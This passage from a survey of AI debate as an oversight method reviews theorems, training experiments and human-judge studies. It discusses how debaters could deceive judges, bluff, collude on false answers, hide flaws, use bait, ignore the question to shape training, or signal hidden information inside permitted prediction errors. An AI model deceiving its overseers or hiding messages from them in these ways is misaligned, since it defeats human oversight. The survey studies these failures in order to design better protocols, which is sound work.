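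The general guarantee has two parts. First, if Alice can find a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every part of it, she earns at least a fixed reward, however powerful Bob is. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to roughly that fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 70% of the time, for example, he can limit her to about 70% of the fixed reward. Developers could use this to monitor training, since a prover whose reward stays well below the fixed amount has not learned to give correct, stable arguments.

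If an argument is not stable, the second half of the guarantee still holds, so Bob can still defeat false claims, but some true claims fail too. A judge who distrusts all long arguments has the same fault, though the protocol rejects only the fragile ones. Mathematical proofs are often rejected because a proof usually needs every line. Splitting the argument into halves instead of 100 parts doesn't help. Each split then has a ρ of 2, but reaching single steps takes seven rounds, and 2^7 is 128. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests that debaters might have to supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate only the parts that rest on noisy evidence.

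The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because the definition of stability used the probability of each part given the others, when it should have used the probability of each part on its own. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and became co-authors.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find a good Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. This shows that a suitable estimator of moderate size exists, but training would have to find it some other way. Even the moderate size depends on Alice splitting claims into only a few parts at a time, because the proof's limit on Bob's computing power grows more than eightfold with each extra part. The single split into 100 parts is a convenient illustration, but it would make that limit far too large to be practical.

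The newer protocol from Li and colleagues, in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile, does not rescue the 100-step argument either. Their lower bound explains why. If steps can be tested only by human judgment, any procedure that is right at least 90% of the time must check at least 80 of the 100 steps, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. They think new rules might get past this limit by exploiting the fact that Alice's computing power is also limited, or by using some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

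### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play the prover and the estimator, using reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. A debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the prover broke this claim down into smaller ones. Both models started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about one billion parameters. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote whether a claim was true.

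The estimator learned after every batch of debates. Its training penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25. The prover learned only once every five batches, which gave the estimator time to adapt to it, as the theory recommends. Training ran for up to 100 batches.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear trend, and its penalty stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou also measured how far the prover's outputs had drifted from those of the original model, and this distance stayed almost constant. They concluded that an untrained prover would probably have behaved about as well. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, although the 8-billion run took four days for 120 batches. In one debate from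 the 3-billion version, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level even though it was given the passage.

These models failed to learn the game, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem applies when Alice can split a claim sensibly and Bob responds to her almost as well as possible, and the models did neither. Guan and Hou write that their results do not refute the framework. The experiment also didn't measure whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, since the debates were shallow and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw.

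The paper's abstract goes further than the results. According to the abstract, the agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative play. But the prover hardly changed from its starting point and mostly lost reward, so it shows no sign of having learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than scale. They may be right, but they list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

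Guan and Hou's estimator also had an advantage that it would not have in the intended use, because it learned from answers that the stronger models supplied for the intermediate claims. In the protocol, a person judges only the last small claim, because nobody has reliable answers for the others on a hard task. Guan and Hou propose first making the stronger models' answers less noisy, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and testing hidden flaws only once both models can play the game.

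### When people are reliably wrong

Prover-estimator debate and its successor treat the final human verdict as correct. A debater can therefore still win by steering the debate towards a mistake that most people share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for rules that would still work if people were wrong about some small fraction of questions and nobody knew which.

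In one proposal, Alice tries to establish a claim, and Bob may name a set of questions that he says people can't be trusted to answer. This set must stay below a fixed limit, say 1% of all questions. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to one of them, Bob can replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any errors within that limit.

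Suppose again that Alice needs a majority of 99 papers and 66 support her. Bob has to overturn 17 of those 66. If the question about each paper makes up 0.1% of all the questions people might face, his 1% allowance lets him overturn only ten, and Alice wins. If each makes up 0.05%, he can overturn 20, and Alice loses even though her claim is true. The rule protects the judge against false claims that exploit human error, but again some true claims lose.

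The example also depends on what "all questions" means, which Irving regards as a serious gap in the proposal. It could mean the questions people normally deal with, but trained debaters may steer towards very unusual ones. If those make up half a percent of normal questions, people could be wrong about every one of them and still be within the 1% limit. It could instead mean the questions that trained debaters put to people. Developers can observe those directly, but they would have to assume that people are right about 99% of them, and people's record on ordinary questions is little evidence for that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect in AI-written research, where training pushes the remaining mistakes towards the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

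Bob's set of distrusted questions could also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The developers reset Cliff after every question so he can't adjust his answers to the debate, and test him on a random sample to check that he stays within the limit. This keeps Bob consistent, but Cliff must work out in advance which human judgments to distrust, and Irving thinks that could be very hard.

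In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that almost any specialised claim might fail. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with a judge who can answer such questions about any program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs. Bob could therefore overturn every relevant answer and stay well within his limit, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge. If real questions are like this, debate could not settle much under a limit loose enough to cover human error.

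Dai also asked how to choose the limit without correct answers to check people's judgments against. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams, given more time, could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise the limit until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method bases the limit on competitiveness rather than safety.

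### How much depends on each human judgment

Systematic errors are especially damaging because a debate may rest on very few human judgments. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that a judge needs to read about 23 bits for a million operations, and proved that no debate can do much better. If the answer depends on a million separate pieces of information, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely changes this minimum.

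This saving depends on Bob being able to find the faulty operation. Suppose instead that all million steps are essential, that each depends on a human judgment Bob can't predict, and that one step is wrong. A procedure that is right 90% of the time would then need at least 800,000 human judgments, according to the bound from Li and colleagues. Obfuscation could therefore turn a debate that a person can judge in a few seconds into one that is impractical for even a group of people to judge.

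Even when Bob finds the step, the verdict depends entirely on how the judge interprets it. If judges misread such steps at random 10% of the time, 10% of verdicts will be wrong, and a majority vote among three independent judges reduces this to 2.8%. If nearly everyone misreads that kind of step in the same way, the vote changes almost nothing, and no other part of the debate can correct the mistake.

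Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine whether juries could help with this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk, but majority voting fails when the jurors share a bias. For example, if seven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If a debater can find a question on which each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right just 29% of the time, which is worse than one person judging alone.

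Adding more jurors of the same kind would make this worse. Diversity, discussion, votes weighted by confidence or a mixture of human and AI jurors might do better, and Carro and colleagues have since tried several of these with real panels. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury should be judged by its accuracy on the worst claim a dishonest debater could steer it to, rather than by its average accuracy, because the debaters in a recursive debate choose which small claim finally reaches the jury.

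## When a bad or provocative argument pays under the rules

Suppose Alice proposes a correct solution and Bob, the critic, knows it is correct. The reward is zero-sum, so Bob receives the share of the judge's votes that go against Alice. If he confirms her solution, the judge may still reject it by mistake 5% of the time, which gives him an average reward of 0.05. If he invents a flaw and the rejection rate rises to 20%, he gets 0.20. Bob gains from a false objection whenever it makes rejection even slightly more likely.

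Inventing flaws can still give Bob a higher reward than telling the truth, even when the judge usually catches him. Suppose the judge always accepts Alice's solution after catching Bob inventing a flaw, and otherwise rejects it half the time. If the judge catches him with probability c, his average reward is 0.5 × (1 − c), which is more than the 0.05 he gets for telling the truth as long as c is below 90%. If the judge catches 17 inventions out of 20, for example, he averages 0.075. Conceding already leaves him close to the lowest possible reward, so he has little to lose by being caught. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics often conceded at first and rarely did so later.

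This explains why Bob would bluff when he has nothing better to say, but not why he would choose a bad argument over a good one. If Alice's solution has a real flaw, he should point it out, unless the judge would find an invented flaw more convincing or a weak argument would provoke a useful reaction.

Bob's temptation to lie also depends on what he gets for agreeing with the other debater. In the 2018 design, both debaters may give the same answer. If the judge then picks a winner at random, agreeing gives Bob an expected score of 0.5, so he should lie only if the lie would win more than half the time.

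Debaters may agree on a false answer even when they know which answer is true. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models such debaters, who choose between two answers and name their choices in turn. If they agree, the human has to accept that answer and credits one of them at random. If they disagree, each presents one piece of evidence per round for its own answer. Each debater wants the credit and also cares very slightly about whether the human ends up right.

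Suppose evidence for the truth is slightly less convincing than evidence for the falsehood, and the debate is long enough for this to outweigh the judge's initial leaning. If Alice names the true answer, Bob can name the false one and take all the credit. So Alice names the false answer and Bob joins her for half the credit, even though both would slightly prefer the judge to be right. With three debaters, the true answer wins in this model. Two debaters together can present enough evidence to beat one, so when the first two disagree, the third earns the same by joining either side and chooses the true answer because of its slight preference for the truth.

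### Charging a debater for a failed bluff

One remedy is to score a failed bluff lower than a concession. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed scoring each turn separately, with the judge assessing each new argument as if nobody will refute it. A debater who makes an objection that looks decisive gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

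In Demski's example, Alice and Bob debate what to do with a $100 bill that someone has found. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the owner may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2. Bob concedes, and both finish on −1.

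If a bluff convinces the judge and the opponent then refutes it with probability p, its expected score is 1 − 2p. Conceding scores 0, so bluffing is the better choice when p is below 0.5.

| Chance that the opponent refutes the bluff | Value if refutation costs 2 points | Value if refutation costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The last column shows why Demski chose a penalty larger than 1. With a penalty of 1, a bluffer would gain a point and at worst lose it again, so any chance of escaping refutation would make bluffing better than conceding.

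The debate also has to last long enough for Alice to refute the bluff. If she would refute it 60% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that the debate ends before she can reply, p is 0.48 and the bluff is worth 0.04. If Bob knows that he has the last turn, p is zero and the bluff is worth a full point, so he does better to save it until then. If the ending is unpredictable, waiting is risky because the debate may end before he uses the bluff.

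Heavier penalties deter more bluffs, but they can also deter honest critics. Suppose Bob has found a real flaw, and Alice can talk the judge out of it 30% of the time. His objection is worth 0.4 on average if the penalty is 2, but −0.5 if the penalty is 5, so he should keep quiet under the heavier penalty.

Demski thought the main advantage of scoring each turn separately was that it gives a debater a reason to stop. Under an ordinary verdict, a losing debater should attack everything the opponent says, even if the attack is unlikely to succeed. With separate scores, earlier losses don't change what a debater can gain or lose from the next bluff.

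Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the scoring could protect liars. Suppose Alice lies, and Bob expects her to answer any honest objection with another convincing lie more than half the time. Bob then loses points on average by objecting, so he concedes and the lie stands. Shah also argued that if every argument, true or false, has some convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game would distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this and conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum reward. He still hoped that honest rebuttals are easier to find, so that training might reach them first.

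The disagreement is therefore partly empirical. The penalty works if judges can usually tell sound refutations from unsound ones. If they can't, it discourages sound objections as well as unsound ones.

### Why designers worry about leaving the zero-sum game

Under Demski's scoring, every convincing objection lowers the debaters' combined score by one point. Suppose each debater has one decisive objection to the other's case. If both use theirs, each finishes on −1. If neither does, each finishes on 0. If only one does, that debater finishes on 1 and the other on −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each debater scores higher by objecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither objects than if both do. The standard criticism of rewards that aren't zero-sum is that debaters might learn not to object, and the judge depends on them to point out each other's mistakes.

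Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the work on feature debates, argued that even well-meant changes could have this effect. In a case that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debate is otherwise even, so mentioning the flaw gives the debater a 55% chance of winning if the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.545 and silence is worth 0.5. If, to encourage clarity, the rules make both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, mentioning the flaw is worth only 0.495, so the debater does better by hiding it.

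The debater in this example works out by itself that silence is to its advantage, without any agreement. Collusion in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to reach, because each debater has to give up a point it could have taken. Demski's scoring suits training that rewards each statement only for the judge's immediate reaction and the opponent's next reply. Such training should push both debaters towards attacking. Debaters that plan further ahead, or that reason about facing a copy of themselves, might behave differently.

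In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a newer reward meant to remove the incentive for false objections without discouraging real ones. They plan to test it in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When the critic agrees with the proposer, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a critic facing a correct answer should agree unless a false objection would win more than half the time. That threshold is much higher than the 5% at the start of this section. But the same payoffs can discourage true objections when the answer is wrong and the flaw is hard to explain. If a true objection would convince the judge only 40% of the time, making it is worth −0.2 on average, so agreeing is better whenever the chance that anyone discovers the shared error is below 20%. On tasks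 without an answer key, only the judge could discover it.

In an earlier part of the same project, the critic picks a side after reasoning that both debaters can see. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiments with human debaters, objected that this resembled a scaffolded grader more than an adversarial debate. Elasky and his co-authors agreed that it wasn't adversarial, and intend to train with both kinds of reward.

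### What the judge should do with a lie

All these rewards depend on how the judge reaches a verdict, and "the most useful true thing" gives the judge little guidance. Demski asked what rule a human judge should follow and found that the obvious ones all reward something undesirable.

The most natural rule is for judges to report what they believe. But catching a debater in a lie doesn't show that the debater's answer is wrong. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of Alice's answer, partly because she spoke first and could choose the best one. Bob then exposes a false supporting claim, of a kind that debaters make twice as often when their answer is wrong. The judge's confidence falls to 82%, and Alice still wins. Her lie doesn't affect her reward if only the verdict counts, but it lowers her reward by eight percentage points if she is rewarded with the judge's confidence.

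An honest judge may also give debaters little reason to support their claims. Demski imagined a judge who must decide the sum of a list of numbers but can add only two numbers at a time. Alice says the total is 92 without explaining why. Bob says it is 91, and that the two halves of the list come to 50 and 41. Alice calls him a liar without saying which half is wrong. Only Bob has offered anything his opponent could attack, and the judge sides with Alice because the first speaker is usually right. The method that let a weak judge count primes requires debaters to break their claims into parts, but Alice does better by refusing when the judge favours the first speaker.

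A stricter rule, suggested by school debating competitions, is that a point stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes it in turn. This gives debaters a reason to answer each other, but it also builds in a last-mover advantage. Whoever speaks last wins the point, so even a judge who applies the rule perfectly will reward a final accusation that nobody had time to answer.

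Demski also considered a rule that the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses. This would punish lies, but the safest strategy would be to make as few checkable claims as possible.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied that the judge should consider how many turns were left when a debater made a claim. If Alice makes a claim with ten turns to go and Bob doesn't challenge it, the judge can assume that she could have defended it for ten turns. If she makes it in the last turn, Bob's silence is not evidence for it, and the judge should believe it only if it is convincing by itself. A debater who justifies an answer should also beat one who doesn't, if the opponent doesn't challenge the justification.

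Under this rule, a critic gains nothing by saving an unsupported attack for the end. In the debate about the list, Bob's breakdown would count in his favour unless Alice challenged one of the halves. Under the rules OpenAI was using in its debate experiments at the end of 2019, her challenge would have started a shorter debate about that half, and the result would have decided the whole debate.

Christiano acknowledged that the assumption behind his rule fails early in training, when debaters miss most of each other's mistakes. He said the open research question was basically how much a judge can infer from an unchallenged claim. The rule also requires judges to discount the last thing they read, however forceful it is, and a judge who can't do that will still reward the last speaker.

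### Winning without answering the question

A debater might also win by ignoring the question. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman imagines a debate on the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes something people could do immediately to make a global catastrophe less likely, and argues that the judge should choose his response. Collman thinks Bob would win, and that sufficiently capable debaters would ignore most questions in this way.

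The argument assumes a judge who cares about consequences and so wants to know which verdict would be best for the world, whatever the instructions say. Such a judge will break the rules if enough is at stake. With extremely capable debaters, a great deal is always at stake, because they have very valuable information to offer. The most valuable information will rarely concern the question asked. Bob could answer "4" and then add his advice, but if answers have a length limit, the debaters still compete to make the most valuable use of the space.

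The judge has read both answers, and could follow Bob's advice and still mark "4" as correct. Collman agrees, but says that the training signal is what matters. The debaters learn from the verdict what to say next time, so Bob can argue that rewarding him will produce more advice of the same kind. Collman compares this to a debate in a burning building about what time to have lunch. One debater says one o'clock and the other says that the building is on fire, and few people would reward the first for sticking to the question.

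One commenter objected that a rational judge would refuse to train debaters to ignore questions if doing so were harmful, and that if it weren't harmful, there would be no problem. Collman answered that the problem is hard because ignoring the question is sometimes right, as in the burning building. A judge can accept the rule in general and still believe that the current case is an exception. From outside, a justified exception looks much like a successful manipulation, so developers lose a useful warning sign.

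Collman considers several remedies:

- Developers could use human verdicts only for training and throw away the answers people have judged. Bob can no longer appeal to what his advice would achieve today, but he can still appeal to what the verdict would teach.
- They could choose judges who follow rules regardless of the consequences. A strong debater might talk such a judge out of it, and Collman doubts that we would want a system built on that judge's values.
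- They could allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Collman thinks this would largely work in practice, but it would exclude many useful questions, and sometimes the only safe answer is that the question rests on a mistake.
- They could add a third system that argues for following the rules. Bob would ignore the question only if he expected to beat that argument more often than not. The extra system might still persuade the judge some of the time, perhaps in 30% of such debates, but developers couldn't rely on it.
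- They could replace the human judge with a system that puts the rules first. Collman suspects this may be necessary, but doesn't know how to build one.

He also expects less trouble if each judge sees only a small part of a debate. A judge who reads 1,000 characters about one sub-claim may see the conclusion that the rules should be set aside, but not the argument for it.

Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem arises under optimal play with human judges who care about consequences, but much less sure when it would matter in practice. He has no experiment to support the argument and asks for ideas on how to test it. The problem seems least worrying when the judge is a model that developers never retrain and ask only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Bob may be able to confuse that judge, but it is unlikely to consider the future of the world when it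 judges the answer.

### Winning arguments that serve another purpose

Bob could also answer the question correctly and still use the debate for something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many ways to win, and that they all earn the same reward. A debater can therefore choose winning arguments that also reveal or suggest something the judge never asked about.

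They demonstrate this with the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which a debater loses if one of its predictions of human judgments is too far off. The allowed error is about a sixth of a percentage point if moving every prediction by one percentage point moves the conclusion by at most one. Within that limit, the debater can shift its predictions slightly up or down to signal the answer to some hidden yes-or-no question without changing its chance of winning. The information each prediction carries grows with the square of the shift, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of predictions.

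The debater deliberately makes each of these predictions slightly worse than it could be, so they are a very mild form of weak argument. The rules tolerate small errors and so do not penalise them. Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which leaves less room for signalling but gives the judge more work. Their calculation measures how much information the transcript contains. A human judge might never notice that information, so the result does not yet show that a debater could manipulate anyone this way.

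### Weak arguments as bait

A bluff works only if the judge doesn't see through it. Bait is a poor argument that a debater makes expecting somebody to see through it, because the reaction is useful. The opponent might waste a turn on it, or get annoyed and overstate their case in reply.

Suppose Bob has one real but subtle objection, and Alice has 100 words to answer him. If she uses them all on the real objection, the judge sides with Bob 40% of the time. If Bob adds a silly objection and Alice uses half her reply on it, she answers his real point less well and his chance of winning rises to 60%. But the silly objection also makes the judge trust him less. If that lowers his chance by ten percentage points, he still wins 50% of the time, which is better than 40%. If it lowers his chance by more than 20 points, he should have left the silly objection out.

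The judging rules affect both sides of this calculation. Under the 2018 rule that one exposed flaw is enough to lose, bait helps Alice, who can refute the silly objection and ignore the subtle one. If every unrefuted point stands, she has to answer everything, and bait becomes much more attractive to Bob. Under Demski's scoring, Bob loses 2 points for a refuted piece of bait, so using it would be worthwhile only if it let him make at least three decisive objections that he couldn't otherwise have made.

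A bad argument can also draw the opponent into a less favourable dispute. In an example from Demski's exchange with Shah, Alice proves that 2 + 2 is 4 by breaking the sum into smaller ones. Bob ignores her proof and says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less than 6. If Alice challenges his false premise, he can support it with another argument of the same kind, and keep doing so until time runs out. Shah suggested making the debaters explore both arguments in parallel, which would at most double the work. Kovařík and Carey's stalling debater gains time in a similar way, by raising problems that take several facts to answer.

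These arguments are about how bait could benefit a debater. Bait appears to be untested in AI debate. The closest evidence concerns weak or irrelevant statements that nobody planned as bait, and it is mixed.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* suggests that weak objections can backfire. To save money, the researchers ran their debaters without hidden reasoning, so critics had to think aloud in front of the judge. A critic would often raise and retract a few supposed flaws before finding a real one, and the researchers write that the judge would be very suspicious by then. If so, bait could make the judge doubt Bob's real objection. But the researchers mention this as a limitation of their set-up and did not measure it. Bait may also do less damage, because a critic that retracts its own objections may look less reliable than one whose weak objection is attacked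 only by the opponent.

In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, by contrast, irrelevant statements helped the dishonest side. The judge could request a reliable check of a statement from the debate. Sometimes it checked an irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, found that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest argument was better. This accounted for about 80% of the cases in which checking made an 8-billion-parameter judge do worse. A 70-billion-parameter judge was less prone to this mistake. A debater could exploit this weakness by including true but irrelevant statements in a false case, so that the judge might check one of them.

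Theoretical models of persuasion can also rule out backfiring by assumption. Sornwanee's judge ignores that debaters select their evidence, so in the two-debater case above, every piece of support makes an answer look more likely. A shrewder judge would expect Bob to lead with his best point and would take a weak opening as a sign that he had nothing better, so deliberately arguing badly would hurt his case even if Alice never replied.

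## Experiments with human judges

People argue badly on purpose when debate rules reward it. A team at OpenAI saw this in the second half of 2019, when it ran debates with people in every role. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters got away with weak arguments and which rules the team added to stop them. A physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has little reason to be careful or even correct. The team hoped that rules that worked on such a physicist would also work on an AI system.

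### Physics debates between people

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

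In the earliest debates, people exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate but still couldn't reliably find the right answer. Elizabeth Barnes later told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The writeup gives no accuracy figures, but it describes the dishonest debaters' tactics in detail.

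Dishonest debaters often dodged questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered. The team responded with the rule described earlier, under which a disputed claim gets its own shorter debate and the result decides the whole contest. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

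Dishonest debaters also won by framing the problem misleadingly. They broke it down in the wrong way and then made statements that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this framing than when they presented their own case. Under the new rules, both sides therefore wrote their arguments at the same time, each with two to four claims, and then both raised objections.

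Ambiguity was harder to deal with, partly because each argument was limited to 250 characters. In the ice debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline. That volume does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the air no longer takes up space underwater. The phrase could also mean the combined volume of ice and air below the waterline. The water would spill if that increased, but it doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

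An honest debater could try to explain the trick, but this didn't work reliably within the character limit. Judges couldn't just punish ambiguity, since honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too.

The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made the claim. The copy knows nothing about the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer will be convenient. In the ice debate, the honest side asks whether "displacement" includes the air:

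- If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
- If the copy says it means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge the refusals.

Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. A debater may ask copies of its opponent the same question perhaps ten times and quote whichever answer it likes, so a liar takes a risk if it doesn't settle on one meaning. If the liar's copies answer "only the ice" 60% of the time and "the ice and the air" otherwise, ten questions will produce both answers more than 99% of the time. In the idealised setting of the 2018 proofs, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP,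 which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

Letting the opponent choose which of ten answers to quote can also hurt an honest debater. If the honest debater's copies misspeak 5% of the time, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote.

The team could not copy a human debater, so it designed substitutes for a copy. In one, which it had not yet tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner answers the same question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then tries to identify which answer came from Bob's partner, and Alice wins the debate if the guess is correct. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest debater should issue this challenge whenever its chances with the judge fall below 50%. Another version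 would compare answers to a yes-or-no question. Its proposer noticed that a debater could win by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might answer it differently.

The team was also unsure how judges should interpret objections. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so the judge learns little from the fact that a debater objected.

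None of these rules solved the problem Barnes ran into when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the faulty step in the argument. Problems like this led to the work on obfuscated arguments.

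All these tactics work through the content of the argument. Barnes suggested to Filan that developers could counter rhetoric by banning political arguments or particular styles, or by having separate monitors watch for anything suspicious, but she did not report results for these ideas.

### Longer debates about stories

In 2022, two studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension rather than physics, using QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One study used single-turn debates and the other used two-turn debates. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make judges more accurate.

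Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection in 2023 and found that debate did help. Their debaters had read the whole story. The judge could question the debaters and continue for any number of rounds, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Of the 19 people who took part as debaters and judges, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the debater and consultant.

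| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New characters quoted per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point advantage for debate between people is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Data collection was also uneven, because the team added consultancy several months after the debates had started. With GPT-4, the formats did not differ significantly.

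One reason is that GPT-4 was a poor liar. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. A judge who catches a consultant lying knows the answer is wrong, but a judge who catches no lie may still doubt the consultant's honesty. GPT-4 also debated badly. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Khan and colleagues later reported 88% accuracy for human judges of debates between AI models on similar questions.

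Michael and colleagues designed the scoring with losing debaters in mind. Only judges lost points for long debates, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly to end the debate sooner. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. Graded scores like this one make gambling less attractive, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. A debater who leaves the judge at 50% scores −1, while a gamble that is equally likely to leave the judge at 90% or 10% scores −1.74 on average, even though the average probability is also 50%.

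Judges chose the wrong answer in about two dozen of the debates between people. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes, sometimes giving one debate several labels. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition. In a quarter, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could refute the other, a problem that requiring a second round would fix.

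Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only about two debates (8%). Provocation may matter more when people care about the subject, and they rarely care about a science-fiction story they haven't read.

Some of the false statements came from honest debaters. In at least one debate, the person defending the right answer lied on purpose because they thought it would help them win. The OpenAI team had told judges to assume one debater was perfectly honest, but Michael and colleagues only told judges to pick the answer the question's author had marked as correct. Even so, judges usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

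### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of the story debates had almost no prior opinion. In 91% of debates, they started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. These judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 with the help of either two AI debaters or one AI consultant.

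Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics showed similar patterns under both formats, so debate's advantage was concentrated among people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

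Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. About half the participants held the true general belief and half the false one.

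Each participant chose between two statements and then read a debate or questioned a consultant. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both formats. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants then chose again, and in two of the five experiments they also discussed the question with others.

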